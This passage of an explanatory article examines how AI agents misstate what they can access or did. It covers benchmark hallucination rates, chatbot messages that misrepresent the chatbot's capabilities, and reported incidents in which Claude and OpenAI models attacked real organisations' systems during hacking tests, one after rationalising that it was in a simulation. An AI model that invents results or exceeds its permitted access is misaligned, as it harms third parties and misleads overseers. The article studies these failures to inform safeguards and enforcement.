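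Another language model labelled the errors in 3,955 runs. The agent had the relevant documentation in about half of them. The "hallucination" label covers invented capabilities, actions and results, and invented facts about the state of the service or the context. The table shows how often six of the nine models received this label. The next column gives the share of runs in which the agent called a function that did not exist, was outdated or was wrong for the task. The last column gives the share of tasks the model completed without documentation.

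| Model | Hallucination | Wrong function | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.3% | 5.7% | 76% |
| Devstral | 20.0% | 9.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.1% | 2.7% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 5.4% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 48.6% | 9.3% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.7% | 35.0% | 29% |

The nine models had an average rate of 36.8% for hallucination and 10.3% for wrong functions. Haiku had one of the lowest rates of wrong functions but one of the highest rates of hallucination, so choosing the right function is evidently a different skill from accurately reporting what happened when using it.

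These percentages are an upper limit on false claims of access or action, because the label also covers other inventions. A run with any inventions counts once, no matter how many it contains or whether the agent later corrected them. The tasks were also deliberately hard. Two thirds of them left out identifiers that the agent had to look up, and without documentation the agents had to discover the available functions by trial and error.

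### What the chat logs can tell

Moore and colleagues provide a rate for ordinary conversation, but their participants were far from typical users. They recruited people who had been harmed, partly through a support group, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. In the logs that identified the model, most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

Gemini 3 Flash checked each chatbot message for 18 features, including whether it misrepresented the chatbot's own capabilities. This label covers claims to abilities or limits that the chatbot doesn't have, overstated certainty about things nobody can check, and promises it can't keep, such as keeping a secret. It applied to 83,342 messages. On average, 36.7% of the chatbot messages in a participant's data had this label, and every participant had received at least five such messages.

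The label is unreliable. Human reviewers checked 20 messages, including 14 that Gemini had labelled, and a majority agreed with the label on only five of those 14. If the same proportion held for all the logs, the true rate would be about 13%, but with a sample this small, chance alone makes anything from about 6% to 22% plausible. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, and Moore and colleagues later thought that one message the majority had rejected probably deserved the label.

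The text of a conversation also doesn't always show what a chatbot could access. Gemini received each message with only the three before it, and the researchers had removed hidden messages, which can contain instructions, tool results or other context. A statement such as "I remember your sister's name" is true only if the software had loaded a note with the name, but the visible conversation may look the same either way.

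Many of the labelled claims also have little to do with files or tools. The researchers' example of a clear case is a message describing physical contact with the user. The chatbot was somewhat more likely to misstate its abilities after the user had treated it as a person. This suggests that the conversation influences such claims, though the chatbot's earlier messages may also have encouraged the user to treat it that way.

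### Agents that left the test

Mistakes about access matter more when the system can act on them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The task in each test was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open.

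Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment, but Anthropic says they used an open path and didn't deliberately try to escape. If so, the models reached the internet without defeating a barrier, and the question is what they believed about the systems they found there.

The three incidents took place in six runs. The models had their usual safety training, but the tests ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds to its released products.

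| Model | Runs | Did it recognise that the target was real? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Yes, eventually | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected it, then decided it was in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Yes, late in the run | Stopped |

Mythos 5 mistook real systems for a staged environment. Early in the run, it reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this was "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was not real, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Gemini 3 had similarly refused to believe that it was 2025. Mythos 5 never reconsidered, and the harmful software it released ran on 15 real systems.

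The model therefore knew the rule and was wrong about whether it applied. Its mistake is easier to understand because such tests often contain realistic details, so nearly everything that looks real to a model in a test is simulated. But the model had reason to stop even if it wasn't sure that the target was real. Suppose finishing an exercise is worth 1 point and attacking a real organisation is worth −1,000. If the model gives a probability *p* to the target being real, continuing is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* is above zero, so *p* must be below about 0.1%. A model that was 99% sure it was in a simulation should still have stopped. Anthropic likewise says that the model's conduct fell short whatever it believed about the environment.

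Of the three models, Opus 4.7 came closest to knowingly passing the limit. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company's systems were real. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, which was a mistake about what it was permitted to do. Anthropic says in its analysis that the models that carried on did so because they assumed this. In describing the incident, however, Anthropic reports such reasoning for only those two runs, and says only that the model carried on in the other two.

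These runs are hard to classify partly because of the prompt. It nominally gave the model no internet access, but it set no limit on where to look for the hidden information. Nobody had told Opus 4.7 which systems it was allowed to attack. We would expect a person to know not to attack a real company without its consent, and the model's safety training should have taught it something similar. Still, ignoring an unstated rule is weaker evidence of deliberate disregard than breaking one stated in the prompt.

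The evidence about what the models believed is also a kind of self-report, since it comes from reasoning they wrote down. That reasoning may leave out whatever made a model continue. Mythos 5's conclusion that it was in a simulation may have led it to carry on, or it may have been a justification for a plan it was already going to follow. Researchers could test this by rerunning the model from the same point with the conclusion reversed and checking whether it stops.

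The internal research model misjudged the situation for most of its run and compromised a real system before noticing that the system was unrelated to the exercise. It then stopped without being told to. It was the newest of the three models, and Anthropic notes that the pattern fits the idea that more advanced models behave better. The two newer models had only one run each, in different tests, so the comparison can't support a stronger conclusion.

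Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Several OpenAI models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment, then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exploiting a vulnerability is better evidence that a system had met a limit than using access that was already open, but it isn't conclusive, because models in a hacking test are supposed to break through barriers. Investigators would need to know how the models understood the scope of the task to tell whether the breach was deliberate or mistaken.

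### Why the cases give no error rate

Anthropic found the six runs in a review of 141,006, a rate of about one in 23,500. This isn't the rate at which the models misjudge their situation, because such an incident could only happen in a run with an open connection to the internet. If only 600 of the runs had one, for example, the six would be 1% of those. The review also looked for unauthorised access to real systems, so it wouldn't have counted a model that wrongly believed it was allowed to attack something and then failed.

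Incidents also become known only when someone looks for them. The earliest of these dated from April 2026, and Anthropic found them in late July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact by then had noticed anything. A company that reviews its records thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its models behave better.

A case report can still show that an error is possible, and sometimes why it happened. Estimating how often it happens requires a set of situations chosen in advance, including many in which the system is right. For instance, one could give an agent some tasks it is permitted to do and some it is not, then record which forbidden tasks it attempts and which permitted ones it refuses. A safer version of the Anthropic case would put the agent in a sealed environment and vary the strength of the signs that the target was real.

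### Telling, checking and enforcing

The simplest remedy is to tell the system in the prompt what it can access. In tests by Pysklo and colleagues, adding the relevant documentation reduced hallucination by 21.2 percentage points, which, given the average of 36.8%, means a fall from about 47% to about 26%. Calls to wrong functions fell from about 20% of runs to 0.5%, and the share of tasks completed rose by 7 points.

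The documentation helped most where the models were least likely to have the information already. It raised scores by 19 points on tasks that used Box's new hubs, compared with 3.4 points on other Box tasks. But when the prompt described all four services, including three that the task didn't need, the average score was about the same as with no documentation, and on one service it was 4 points lower.

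A prompt can also be wrong and mislead a model that trusts it. In the Anthropic tests, the prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access, which gave the models a reason to explain away evidence that there was. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope, but it hasn't reported testing this.

Another advantage of that proposal is that an instruction to attack only certain named machines still applies if the developer is wrong about the network. A statement that there is no internet access gives the agent no guidance if it turns out to be false. A developer who wants to limit what an agent does should therefore state what it may do, as well as what the developer believes it can reach.

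The software can let the agent look up its current tools and permissions instead of relying on a fixed prompt, so its answer can reflect a change made a minute earlier. Pysklo and colleagues found that agents that looked up a correct value after running into trouble usually scored higher than those that didn't, and that repeating the same failed action was associated with lower scores. This doesn't prove that looking things up caused the higher scores, since agents may behave differently on easier tasks.

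Looking something up helps only if the agent thinks to do it and accepts the result. In runs where the model tried to recover from a problem, Llama 4 Scout checked that the conditions for an action were met in 20% of them, compared with 69% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Mythos 5 had evidence that it was on the real internet but found reasons to dismiss it. An agent that checks the network learns only what it can reach, so it also needs a record of what it is allowed to do, which someone must keep up to date.

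An agent can't always find out by checking whether a service is real. Pysklo and colleagues built copies of office software that give the same response as the real service to every request the tasks require. An agent that makes only those requests sees the same text either way, so it can't reliably tell which one it is using. This makes the copies useful for measuring the agent's ordinary behaviour, but failing to tell the difference is dangerous if the environment turns out to be real.

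Limits enforced outside the model don't depend on what the model believes. The software can refuse to open a file, or send all network traffic to a copy of the service, as the office tests did. An agent that confuses the copy with the real service then does no damage. When it works, enforcement is therefore the safest remedy for actions with serious consequences. Anthropic and its partner mistakenly believed their environment was sealed. Anthropic now says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

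Several safeguards are better than one only if they can fail separately. If a prompt and a network block each fail once in 100 runs, independently of each other, both will fail in one run in 10,000. In the Anthropic tests they weren't independent, because the people who set up the test believed the block was in place and so wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access. That one mistake made both safeguards fail. An automatic attempt to reach the internet from inside the environment would have been a more independent check, since its result wouldn't have depended on what anyone believed.

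However, enforcement doesn't make an agent's reports more accurate. If a system blocks an action without explanation, the agent may invent a result, as Haiku did when it received empty responses. An explicit message that the action was refused, and why, gives the agent something true to report. For a user, the best evidence that an action happened is a record from the software that carried it out. If an app displays "Updated saved memory" only after it has stored the note, that notice is more trustworthy than the assistant's promise to remember.
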